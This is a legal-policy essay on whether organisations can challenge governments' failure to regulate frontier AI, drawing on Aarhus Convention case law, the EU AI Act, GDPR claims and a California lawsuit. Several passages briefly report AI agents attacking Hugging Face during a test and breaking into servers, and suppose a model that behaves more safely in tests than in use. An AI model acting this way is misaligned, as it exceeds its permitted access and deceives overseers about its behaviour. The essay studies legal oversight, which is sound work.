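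If hospitals and banks depended on a particular AI model, a government could use the same reasoning to keep it in service after a court found its approval unlawful. An organisation would have a much better chance of stopping the model by suing before anyone relied on it.

### The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. After regulators exposed the deception in 2015, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, Germany's motor transport authority, made the company remove the software. Volkswagen's replacement cleaned the exhaust at the full rate only when the outside temperature was above 15°C, so in colder weather the cars emitted more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The authority approved the replacement for certain models in June 2016.

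Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental organisation, challenged the approval in a regional administrative court. EU law bans defeat devices, which are parts or software that weaken emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen relied on one of the few exceptions, for devices that protect the engine. But the court doubted that it could hear the case, because German law let recognised organisations contest permits for projects such as power stations but not approvals of products.

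The Court of Justice ruled in favour of the organisation in November 2022 (case C-873/19). It told national judges to disapply standing rules that blocked such cases. It also held that a state may use the national "criteria" mentioned in Article 9(3) to decide who can sue, but not to make a whole category of decisions exempt from challenge. Germany therefore could not exclude disputes about cars while allowing disputes about power stations. The court found it irrelevant that the EU had adopted the ban on defeat devices to harmonise the car market, because the ban also served to reduce pollution.

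The court interpreted the exception narrowly. A manufacturer may use such a device only if it is strictly necessary to prevent sudden engine damage or an accident that would endanger people while driving, and no other technical solution existed at the time of the approval. A device that would have to operate for most of the year can never qualify. The average temperature in Germany is around 10°C, so Volkswagen had little basis for claiming the exception. In February 2023 the German court found the approval unlawful, and Volkswagen and the authority appealed.

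The rule Deutsche Umwelthilfe relied on largely explains why it succeeded where TestBioTech had failed. A judge can determine whether software reduces exhaust cleaning on an ordinary cool day without deciding how many people will fall ill. In TestBioTech's case, the judge had to review whether a scientific agency had assessed a risk adequately, and courts defer to the experts on that question. An AI law that only required "adequate" safety testing would put claimants in TestBioTech's position. Claimants could more easily enforce a ban on releasing a model that its developer knows behaves more safely in tests than in use.

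### Why product approvals are closer to AI than factory permits

A factory permit covers one site. The people who live nearby are obvious claimants, an inspector can visit, and the authority can adapt the conditions to the local river. When an authority approves a car or a soybean, it approves a design that the company will copy many times and sell across a continent, so no local group is the obvious claimant. The danger depends on how the product works and how people use it, and most of the evidence about that is in the company's files and test results. The same is true of an AI model that millions of people use at once.

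Products also change after approval. The Volkswagen dispute was about a software update, and AI developers often update their models too. If organisations could challenge only the original approval, a company could release a model with safeguards and remove them in a later update.

The power to withdraw an approval is also more useful for some products than for others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every user more quickly than a carmaker can recall its cars. If the developer has published the model's weights, a successful lawsuit would come too late to take the model out of use.

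Organisations could use the ordinary rules on permits to challenge a data centre, which does have neighbours. But the case would be about its water use, noise or generators, and the planning authority would have no reason to consider what the models inside can do.

Product approval is an imperfect match for AI because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. The GMO amendment covers the deliberate release and sale of an organism, but not its accidental escape from a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to an escape, since OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. A right copied from Article 6 bis would have given the public no say over that test.

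### What frontier AI has and what it lacks

Claimants in these cases had a decision to contest and a legal standard to measure it against. They could usually find technical information or produce it themselves.

| | Decision to contest | Legal standard | Technical information available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified soybeans | The Commission's authorisation | The safety requirements of the EU's GMO regulation | EFSA's published opinion and scientific literature |
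| Hinkley Point C | The UK's consent for the reactors | The duty to notify the public concerned | The developer's environmental assessment |
| Doel | An act of parliament | The duty to assess the project before approving it | Incomplete, because Belgium had made no assessment |
| Volkswagen software | The motor authority's approval | The ban on defeat devices | Emissions tests on cars that anyone can buy |
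| Frontier AI | Usually none before release | In the EU, duties to assess and reduce serious risks | Developers' own reports and outside tests of released models |

The most serious gap is the lack of a decision to challenge. An approval gives an organisation a start date for the time limit on challenges, a file with the authority's reasons, and a decision that a judge can annul. Without one, the organisation has to show that the regulator had a legal duty to act and failed to do so.

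Some places have legal standards for frontier AI, but the EU's duties to assess and reduce risk are more like the GMO regulation than the ban on defeat devices. Claimants would probably face the same problem as TestBioTech, which had to show that an expert judgment was implausible.

They would also have less information than TestBioTech had. EFSA, a public agency, publishes an opinion on each crop, which TestBioTech could examine line by line. For most AI models, the fullest account of the risks comes from the developer, which largely decides what to include. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, as Deutsche Umwelthilfe could test a car, but they cannot test one that the developer uses only internally.

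## What organisations can already challenge about frontier AI

The EU has binding rules for frontier AI and an authority to enforce them, so an organisation there can at least point to a duty that someone may have neglected. Articles 53 to 55 of the EU's AI Act require companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to document their models, among other things. Companies with the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole) and report serious incidents.

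The duties began in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce risks and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn, according to its help desk for the Act.

### Who may complain to the AI Office

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, normally a national body that checks products on sale. The complainant does not have to show harm. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, expressly includes public interest organisations among those who may complain.

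The AI Office handles some of these complaints itself, mainly those about systems that a company has built on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and those about AI inside very large online platforms. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* tells people not to use the form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An organisation could therefore use it to complain that a chatbot hides that it is a machine, but not that the developer never checked whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, which is the more important question for frontier AI.

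Only downstream providers, who build AI systems on someone else's model, have a formal right to complain about breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify and to supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. These providers have reasons not to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a company complaining about its own supplier must give its name, and that the supplier may get to read the file.

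A campaign group might try to qualify as a downstream provider by building its own AI system. The definition of a provider on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers any legal person that develops an AI system and puts it into service, and the Act does not require the provider to charge for it. An organisation that offered the public a free chatbot based on a frontier model would therefore arguably qualify. The Commission might reject a complaint from a group that had built its chatbot only to qualify, and the complaint could concern only a model already on the EU market. A model that a developer uses only internally has no downstream providers.

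Article 90 of the Act lets its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU (European Commission, *Article 90*). At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). An organisation can send the panel its evidence, but has no right to an alert or even a reply.

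People who work with AI providers can report breaches anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and follow the progress of their reports. An organisation could help an engineer to use the tool but could not file a report of its own.

### If the Commission does nothing

None of these routes obliges the Commission to act. When the panel sends an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for enforcing the model rules, provides that the Commission "may" open proceedings against a company. In an emergency, it may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. Only the accused company can see the file. A downstream provider whose complaint led to proceedings can comment before the Commission closes them, but has no such right if the Commission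 never opens any.

Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, a national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a system that the office supervises. The office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. An organisation could try to persuade a sympathetic authority to make such a request, although the procedure covers AI systems and not breaches of the rules for AI models.

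Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the AI Office is doing anything. The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and keeps fines and withdrawals for cases where these fail. That is a reasonable way to start enforcing a new law. But if an organisation accused the office of inaction, the office could reply that it was discussing the problem with the developer, and the organisation would struggle to show that the discussions were achieving nothing.

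Suppose a developer releases a powerful model in the EU without the required evaluation, and the Commission's AI Office knows but takes no action. An organisation could try to sue under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers failures to act by EU institutions. It would first have to call on the Commission to act. If the Commission did not respond within two months, the organisation would have another two months to sue. But private claimants can use Article 265 only if the Commission should have adopted an act that was addressed to them or concerned them directly and individually. A decision against an AI developer would be addressed to the developer, and the Plaumann test for individual concern would probably exclude the organisation. Even if the organisation passed that test, it would have to show that the Commission had a duty to act where the law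 says only that it "may".

It would be hard for an AI safety group to challenge the Commission's failure to enforce the model rules. In 2005, the Court of Justice held that max.mobil, an Austrian phone company, could not challenge the Commission's refusal to act on part of the company's complaint about the fees Austria charged mobile operators. Because max.mobil competed in that market, it had a more obvious interest in the Commission's decision than an AI safety group would have in the enforcement of the model rules.

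EU competition law is more generous. If the Commission rejects a complaint, a complainant with a legitimate interest is entitled to a formal decision, which it can challenge in court. In 1994 BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, persuaded an EU court to annul the Commission's refusal to pursue its complaint about restrictions on Japanese car imports into the United Kingdom. The AI Act contains no similar right, but the example suggests that the legislature could add one without disrupting the EU's system of remedies.

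An environmental organisation might also try requesting internal review under the Aarhus Regulation. The AI Act includes environmental protection among its aims and requires model providers to document energy consumption, so part of it may count as environmental law. If a developer left out the energy figures and the Commission did not act, the organisation could perhaps ask the Commission to review that failure. This argument is untested, and would be much weaker if the missing document were an assessment of cyberattack risks. Most AI safety organisations could not request a review because environmental protection is not their primary objective.

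Organisations can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot issue binding decisions. They can also request documents under the EU's general access rules. If the Commission refuses, they have standing to sue because the refusal is addressed to them. The Commission would probably cite commercial secrets or the need to protect its investigation, and the EU courts have accepted a presumption of confidentiality for some other kinds of investigation files.

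The AI Act gives organisations much less than Article 9(3) of Aarhus gives them in environmental matters. The Compliance Committee rejected the British argument that a right to ask an authority to act was a sufficient "challenge". Article 85 of the AI Act grants a right of that kind, and it does not extend to the Act's rules on AI models.

### Consumer and data protection claims

The European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms that the right to complain exists alongside other remedies in EU and national law. One of these, under Directive 2020/1828, may be more useful to organisations than the AI Act's own procedures. The directive lets approved consumer organisations, called qualified entities, sue companies that break listed EU laws and harm, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. The AI Act adds its own rules to that list, and under the European Union's amendments this has applied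 since 27 July 2026.

An organisation seeking a court order to stop a breach does not have to prove that any consumer has lost money or that the company was negligent. To bring cases in other member states, it must be non-profit and independent and have actively protected consumers for at least twelve months. An AI safety group could meet these conditions if it also did consumer work, or it could supply evidence to a consumer association that had already qualified.

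It is unclear whether such an organisation could enforce the model rules, and no court seems to have decided the point. Developers would argue that the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them, so a national judge cannot decide whether a company assessed its model's risks adequately. The organisation could reply that the legislature added the whole Act to the list, including those rules. The organisation would also need consumers whose interests were at stake, and they would be hard to find if the developer had kept the model for its own research. Because the defendant would be the company, a victory would not establish that the Commission had neglected its job.

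Data protection law allows claims against an inactive authority. Under Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them. If the data protection authority does not deal with the complaint, or says nothing about its progress for three months, the organisation can take the authority to court on their behalf. Member states may also let organisations act without anyone's authorisation.

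The privacy organisation noyb has used the GDPR against AI developers. In March 2025 it complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having killed two of his sons. The complaint was possible because the false statement was about an identifiable person. The GDPR would have been of little help if the model had given accurate instructions for attacking a power station.

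Organisations can also lose on the merits. In May 2025 a regional consumer association from Germany asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. The court let the association bring the case but refused the order. The Court of Justice also held in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach of the GDPR does not always have to impose a penalty or other corrective measure. Even this relatively strong right therefore guarantees that an authority deals with a complaint properly, but leaves it some choice about what to do about a breach.

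### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty contains no right modelled on Aarhus, although it looks like the obvious place for one.

Article 14 requires parties to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, and to let the people concerned complain to the competent authorities. These provisions suit someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit, but an organisation worried about a future accident has no violation to remedy yet. Unlike Aarhus, the treaty does not deem organisations to have an interest, so their standing depends on national law.

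Other provisions give governments considerable discretion. They may apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks by other appropriate means. They don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty might therefore have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but an organisation would still have needed a national law to sue under.

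The treaty relies for oversight on national bodies and a conference of the parties, to which governments must report. The conference can hold public hearings, but members of the public cannot file complaints that a party has broken the treaty. In this respect the treaty is far weaker than Aarhus, whose Compliance Committee let one German politician challenge the British government's handling of Hinkley Point.

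According to the Council of Europe (2026), its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Signing does not make a state a party. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Japan, Iceland and Georgia, among others, as having signed but not ratified. It is unclear whether enough states have since ratified.

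### The United Kingdom has the courts but lacks the statute

An English organisation would have little trouble establishing standing. In judicial review, the procedure for challenging public authorities, a claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, won a High Court challenge to British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The court granted it standing partly because the issue was important and nobody else was likely to sue.

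The test has limits. In 2022 the High Court held that the Good Law Project lacked standing to challenge certain pandemic appointments, because its stated aims were so broad that it would otherwise have standing in almost any case against the government. An organisation with a record of work on AI safety would be closer to the World Development Movement, which was granted standing.

An organisation would still need to show that the government had broken a law. Friends of the Earth and other organisations won a case about Britain's net zero strategy in 2022 because the Climate Change Act obliges ministers to prepare policies for meeting carbon budgets and to explain them to Parliament. The court could compare the strategy with those duties. No equivalent act obliges a minister to limit the risks of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, but no statute requires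 companies to submit their models for testing.

An organisation also could not rely on the government's announcement in July 2024 that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models. In *Wheeler*, a 2008 case about a promised referendum on an EU treaty, the High Court refused to treat a political promise as a legal duty to introduce a bill. Ordering ministers to introduce one would have interfered with Parliament's proceedings.

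The Human Rights Act, the most obvious alternative, does not allow a challenge to the government's failure to propose an AI act. It prohibits public authorities from violating rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, including by inaction, but expressly excludes a failure to propose legislation to Parliament. Only victims can rely on the Act, so an organisation may be unable to bring a claim under it even if it has a sufficient interest for ordinary judicial review. A challenge to the absence of an AI act would therefore have to go to Strasbourg, where the organisation would face the difficulties described in connection with *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

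An organisation can still challenge regulators that have relevant powers under other laws, such as the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. These regulators have wide discretion. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that the commissioner need not reach a final view on the merits of every complaint. A regulator that refused even to consider complaints about AI would be easier to challenge.

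### American state laws leave enforcement to officials

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Employees may sue over retaliation for reporting certain dangers, but outside organisations have no right to enforce the act. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the state's attorney general and creates no private right to sue.

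Suppose a developer in California hides a serious incident and the attorney general does nothing. A court would be very unlikely to order the attorney general to sue, because prosecutors decide which cases to bring. Californians elect their attorney general, so an organisation could publicise the incident and hope that voters care.

A failure to implement the law might be easier to challenge, because the act also gives state bodies some definite tasks. From 2027, for example, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents. California courts can order officials to perform a clear duty, and have long allowed citizens without a personal interest to seek such an order if the duty is public and the question is important. An organisation could probably use this procedure if the office never produced the report. The order would give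 the organisation information about AI risks, but it would not make any model safer.

### The lawsuit to freeze new models

Organisations have no right to enforce these laws, so they have sued the developers under older ones. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a California state court. They want the court to forbid each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its current best, according to Athrappully (2026), *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

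The organisations, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Courts can use it to enforce other laws that give private parties no right to sue. The complaint accuses the companies of endangering the public, interfering with computer systems and violating the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI. To connect the companies to attacks by their AI agents, it cites another California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

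Until 2004 the Unfair Competition Law allowed something very close to an actio popularis, because anyone could sue on behalf of the general public. Voters then amended it after complaints that lawyers were using it to extract settlements from small businesses. Private claimants must now have lost money or property. This explains why the non-profits in the case say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from advanced AI, as reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

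In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The time had to be spent protecting the association's mission, and preparing the lawsuit did not count. The AI claimants may well satisfy this rule. But an organisation that had put no resources into the problem would fail it even if it were right about the danger, and the rule has no obvious connection with how well a group understands AI.

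The order they want may be a larger obstacle. The judge would have to define and measure capability, then supervise five companies' research. Under this law, California judges can refuse orders that would require them to take over a regulator's work or decide complex economic policy. The companies could argue that this is a matter for legislators. OpenAI had already made a related argument against a Hawaii resident who sued in federal court to keep its products out of the state until it could show that they were safe. In Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he writes that the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president.

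The non-profits could respond that they are asking the court to apply existing law, and judges sometimes stop dangerous business practices. A narrower request would be easier to defend. For example, a judge could bar a company from connecting its agents to the internet during hacking tests without deciding how capable all future models may be.

The court had not ruled in the California case by mid-November. Even a complete victory would bind only five companies. Other developers could carry on as before, and the state would still have no duty to regulate anyone.

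### Data centres come within Aarhus, but models do not

The Aarhus Convention already lets people request official information on the energy and water use of the data centres where companies train and run AI, and challenge the data centres' permits. The Convention's list of activities that require public participation does not include data centres, but it does include combustion installations with a heat input of at least 50 megawatts. A large site's backup generators can reach that threshold. Generators that are 40% efficient, for instance, need a heat input of 50 megawatts to supply 20 megawatts of electricity.

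These claims can succeed. In the United Kingdom, Foxglove and Global Action Plan challenged the government's approval of a large data centre at Iver, west of London. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a legal error when it decided that the project needed no environmental impact assessment.

The Convention covers effects on human health and safety only if they come through the environment. It therefore covers exhaust from a data centre's generator, but not a cyberattack by a model running there. Blocking a data centre might slow a developer down, but the company could train the same model with the same flaws elsewhere.

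### No known case against a state for failing to regulate

No organisation seems to have sued a government specifically for failing to regulate frontier AI, though a lower-court case could easily have escaped international attention. This is unsurprising because in most places claimants would have no clear duty to rely on, and in the EU the Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

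Organisations have had more success against governments' own use of algorithms. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch state from using SyRI, a system that linked personal data to identify possible welfare fraud, after several organisations sued. The court found that the law authorising the system violated the right to private life. That case concerned something the state had done, and the judges had a specific law to examine. They would have no such law to examine if organisations claimed that the state had done too little about private developers.

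Companies that object to AI rules can sue the state more easily than people who want stricter ones. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A company that has to comply with a rule can point to the cost, so its standing is rarely in doubt. The people whom the rule protects usually cannot show a comparable loss if the state weakens it or never adopts it. As a result, courts hear more challenges to AI rules for going too far than for not going far enough.

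The table sets out the position in late 2026.

| Route | Who may use it | Against whom | State inaction covered | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Companies, through a complaint to an authority | Can prompt enforcement, but not of the model rules | No published outcome known |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers | Model providers, through a complaint to the Commission | Can prompt enforcement of the model rules | No published outcome known |
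| EU treaty, Article 265 | Claimants directly and individually concerned | The Commission | Failure to enforce, if it had a duty to act | No AI case known |
| EU consumer actions | Qualified consumer organisations | Companies | None | No ruling on the model rules known |
| GDPR, Article 80 | Organisations acting for individuals, or on their own where national law allows | Companies and data protection authorities | Failure to handle complaints about personal data | Complaints against OpenAI |
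| Framework Convention on AI | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | No complaint against a party for inaction | The EU has ratified |
| UK judicial review | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Public authorities | Failure to enforce or implement, if a statute imposes a duty | No frontier AI statute to enforce |
| California and New York frontier AI laws | The attorney general | Developers | None directly; a California court might enforce a state body's reporting duty | No claim by an organisation known |
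| California's Unfair Competition Law | Organisations that have lost money or property | Companies | None | Case filed in November 2026 |
| Aarhus rights over data centres | The public concerned, for permits | Permitting authorities | Breaches of environmental law only | UK government conceded the Iver case |

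## Drafting a right to challenge failures to regulate AI

No AI law now in force lets a civil society organisation ask a court to make a regulator enforce the rules on frontier models. A legislature creating such a right would have to decide who may sue, which laws and kinds of inaction they may sue over, and how closely judges may examine the regulator's reasons.

### Who may sue

The simplest rule would let anyone sue. This would avoid disputes about standing and let a lone engineer with good evidence go to court at once. But a developer could use the same rule, through an employee if necessary, to make the regulator investigate a rival. A court that rejects a badly prepared case may also set a precedent that hurts later claimants with better ones. And a right open to everyone can lose public support, as California's Unfair Competition Law did before voters narrowed it in 2004.

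A rule that gives standing only to affected people avoids most of this. If a model's agents break into a company's servers, the company has the logs and knows what it lost. But it may prefer to settle quietly, especially if it depends on the developer's products. The rule would also give no one standing until the break-in had happened.

Recognised organisations can fill that gap. ClientEarth's *Access to justice in European Union law* (2019) argues from experience across the EU that public authorities will not close the enforcement gap alone, so citizens and organisations must support them or even act in their place. ClientEarth brings such lawsuits itself and so has an interest in this conclusion. But the Volkswagen case supports it, because the German motor authority had approved the software that Deutsche Umwelthilfe contested.

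A sensible clause would give standing to both affected people and recognised organisations. It is harder to write recognition criteria that exclude front groups without excluding the people who understand the subject.

### Size, age and purpose

Sweden required an association to have at least 2,000 members, an environmental purpose and three years of activity in the country before it could appeal. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the membership threshold, which had prevented a local association, Djurgården-Lilla Värtans Miljöskyddsförening, from appealing against the consent for a cable tunnel in Stockholm. Advocate General Sharpston concluded, according to InforMEA, that EU law ruled out any minimum number of members, but the court's judgment of 15 October 2009 did not go that far. The Swedish Supreme Court then set aside the decision to dismiss the association's appeal.

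A drafter could therefore probably require 50 members without breaching EU law, but it is unclear what meeting that threshold would show about an organisation. Some of the groups that know most about frontier models are research institutes with a dozen staff and no members, while a petition website could sign up 2,000 people in an afternoon. One benefit of having members is that they can vote out leaders who bring foolish lawsuits. An organisation without members could provide some of the same accountability by publishing its accounts and the names of its board members.

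A minimum age keeps out groups set up for a single case. The EU requires a group to have existed for more than two years before it can request internal review, so one that experts founded in January 2026 could not act until 2028. By then, developers would probably have replaced every model that had worried its founders. One year seems long enough. Judges could be allowed to waive that requirement for a group whose staff had a strong record elsewhere, but defendants would then repeatedly contest the waiver. It would be simpler for a very new group to give its evidence to an older one.

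The purpose requirement needs more careful drafting than it does in environmental law. To request internal review in the EU as a recognised organisation, a group must have environmental protection as its primary objective. If a drafter replaced those words with "AI safety", the clause would exclude a patients' association worried about diagnostic software, or a union of power station engineers. A better clause would require one of the organisation's stated purposes to cover the kind of harm at issue. That purpose must be reasonably specific, or the organisation will risk being refused standing, as the Good Law Project was in 2022. "Protecting hospital patients" would be specific enough for a case about attacks on hospitals, but "promoting good government" would not.

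A clause also shouldn't require an organisation to have its seat in the country. Aarhus forbids discrimination on that basis, and because the field has few experts, a small country may have no suitable organisation of its own.

### Groups that take developers' money

Money from AI developers creates two dangers. A company might pay a group to challenge the regulator over its treatment of a competitor. A group friendly to the industry might also deliberately bring a weak case and lose it, setting a precedent that helps developers.

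A ban on all such money would be too strict, because developers give some outside researchers free access to their models or pay them to test new ones. Excluding those researchers would reserve the right for groups that had never examined a model closely. A duty to disclose the money would be too weak on its own, because a judge who learned that a rival company was paying for the lawsuit would still have no ground for rejecting it.

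A ceiling on funding from AI developers is a reasonable compromise. If it were a tenth of an organisation's income, a group that raised £400,000 a year could accept up to £40,000 from them. Any percentage is arbitrary, and companies could avoid the ceiling by having their founders donate privately. But counting shareholders' gifts as well would exclude much of the field, since some of the largest donors to AI safety work have invested in AI companies. The clause could instead apply the ceiling only to the companies' own money, require organisations to disclose large gifts from investors, and disqualify any organisation that lets a developer direct its lawsuit.

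Someone must also decide whether an organisation meets the criteria. A public register would settle the question before any dispute arises, but it would let a ministry turn away its critics, which a judge has less reason to do. The clause could let organisations register in advance, with a right of appeal, and otherwise leave the decision to the court that hears the case.

### How English courts read "relating to the environment"

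Article 9(3) covers breaches of national law "relating to the environment". Claimants in England have an incentive to argue that their cases fall within those words, because the courts then limit the costs they may have to pay. The fullest analysis of the phrase is in the Court of Appeal's *HM Treasury & Anor v Global Feedback Limited* (2025).

Global Feedback, an environmental charity, challenged regulations that reduced tariffs on Australian imports under a trade agreement. It argued that ministers had mishandled evidence that beef production causes more greenhouse gas emissions in Australia than in Britain. The statute behind the regulations is about customs duties, but one section requires ministers to have regard to relevant international arrangements. The charity said these included the UN climate treaty, and a High Court judge accepted that this brought the case within Article 9(3).

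The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Article 9(3) applies only if the purpose of the law the defendant allegedly broke is to protect or regulate the environment. It isn't enough that the decision affects the environment, or that the claimant complains about such an effect. The section on international arrangements failed the test because it is a general instruction to consider relevant matters.

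The Court of Appeal relied partly on the treaty's history. A draft from 1996 would have given access to justice in "matters related to the protection of the environment", but the negotiators chose narrower wording about breaches of particular laws. The French text, which has equal force, refers to national environmental law. The court also pointed out that Article 9(3) covers breaches by private persons. On the charity's broader reading, someone could sue a neighbour for breaking any law if the breach affected the environment, and the judges doubted that governments had agreed to that.

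A single section of a statute, such as a rule against pollution from ships in a general maritime law, can satisfy the test even if the rest of the statute is about something else. Official policies can count too. In *Venn*, an earlier case about a house in a neighbour's garden, the claimant relied on a draft local plan that restricted building on gardens. The court accepted this because Parliament had chosen to protect the environment largely through planning policies that officials must take into account. General principles of public law, such as the duty to act rationally, count only when an official breaks them while applying an environmental law.

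This test excludes some cases that most people would call environmental. In 2021 a judge applied Article 9(3) to a challenge against $1.15 billion of British export finance for a gas project in Mozambique, remarking that it was hard to imagine a more typical environmental claim. The Court of Appeal said she was wrong, because the export finance statute has no environmental purpose.

A sheep farmer with grazing rights on Burnhope Moor in County Durham did better in 2026. He wanted a share of farm subsidies that the government had refused him. The government first accepted that his was an Aarhus claim, then changed its mind after *Global Feedback*. Solicitors Journal's *Peart v Defra* reports that the High Court ruled that it was an Aarhus claim, because the subsidy legislation requires farmers to keep their land in good agricultural and environmental condition. According to Francis Taylor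 Building's *Aarhus Costs Protection in Agricultural Subsidy Judicial Reviews*, a note from a barristers' chambers, the judge applied the Court of Appeal's test.

Only the purpose of the law matters under this test, so a man seeking money fell within Article 9(3) while a charity worried about the climate did not. The test's advantage is that a judge can usually apply it at the start of a case by reading the statute. But a challenge to ministers' irrational reasoning about a grave environmental risk falls outside Article 9(3) if they were acting under a trade or finance law.

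The test may not last, because the charity, now called Foodrise, has appealed to the UK Supreme Court. The court's case page, *R (on the application of Foodrise Ltd) v His Majesty's Treasury* (2025), lists the hearing for 11 June 2026. Friends of the Earth (2026) intervened to argue that the Court of Appeal had read Article 9(3) too narrowly. The Supreme Court does not seem to have given judgment yet.

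### Wording for AI

Replacing "the environment" with "artificial intelligence" would import this dispute and make it worse, because many of the laws that could restrain a dangerous model appear unrelated to AI. A ban on unauthorised access to computers predates frontier AI by decades, and safety rules for power stations are meant to keep the electricity on. Under a strict purpose test, an organisation could not enforce either law.

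One solution is to list the relevant statutes, as the EU does for consumer actions. Everyone would then know what was covered, but the list would need constant updating, and a government could weaken the right by leaving a new law off it. Another is to cover any law whose breach might increase the risks from AI. That could include customs duties on computer chips, because cheaper chips help companies train larger models. Judges would probably interpret such broad wording narrowly, as they did in *Global Feedback*.

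A definition based on what a law controls should work better. It could cover "any provision, in whatever enactment, that protects the public from harm and sets conditions on how anyone develops, tests, secures, releases or uses a frontier AI model, or requires an authority to supervise these activities". To preserve the result in *Venn*, it should also cover any standard or policy that such a provision requires an authority to apply.

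Under this wording, the ban on unauthorised access to computers counts when someone uses a model to break it. Chip tariffs do not count because they set no conditions on how anyone uses the chips. A subsidy for a data centre would count only if the subsidy law required safety tests, which would make it similar to the farming scheme in *Peart*. Copyright law restricts what developers may use for training, but it would probably be excluded because its purpose is to protect authors and publishers. A legislature that wanted organisations to enforce copyright could name it expressly.

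### A power, a duty and a human right

The right to sue achieves little if the regulator has no duty to act. Drafters can easily overlook this because a generous rule on standing is simple to announce, while a duty to enforce commits the government to spending money.

If a statute says that a regulator "may" order safety measures, an organisation can challenge a refusal only on limited grounds. In *Global Feedback*, the Court of Appeal summarised the English rule that officials must consider anything the statute expressly or impliedly requires them to consider, and anything so obviously important that it would be irrational to leave it out. They may ignore other relevant matters, and they decide how much weight to give even the mandatory ones, within the bounds of rationality. A drafter can therefore make a refusal somewhat easier to challenge by listing matters that the regulator must consider,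 such as earlier break-ins by the same model.

Organisations do sometimes win cases about unused powers. A British act of 2023 allowed ministers to require traceability for precision-bred organisms, whose gene edits could also have come from traditional breeding. The ministers' 2025 regulations let these organisms into the food chain without requiring traceability, even though organic farmers have to keep them out of their products. The campaign group Beyond GM and organic farmers sued, and the High Court found that the ministers had acted irrationally, according to Mondaq's *Food For Thought*. The claimants could attack the regulations as a decision with an obvious gap. Groups challenging a failure to regulate AI will often lack that advantage, because a regulator that does nothing makes no such decision.

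A duty to consider is somewhat stronger. In New South Wales, a planning rule required the authorities to consider conditions that would minimise a mine's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the coal overseas. A community group argued that the planning commission had not done this before it approved the expansion of the Mount Pleasant coal mine. In 2026 Australia's High Court ruled for the group by three votes to two, as Hindustan Times reported in *Australia’s top court puts fossil fuel developers on notice*. But a commission that only has to consider conditions can consider them properly and then impose none.

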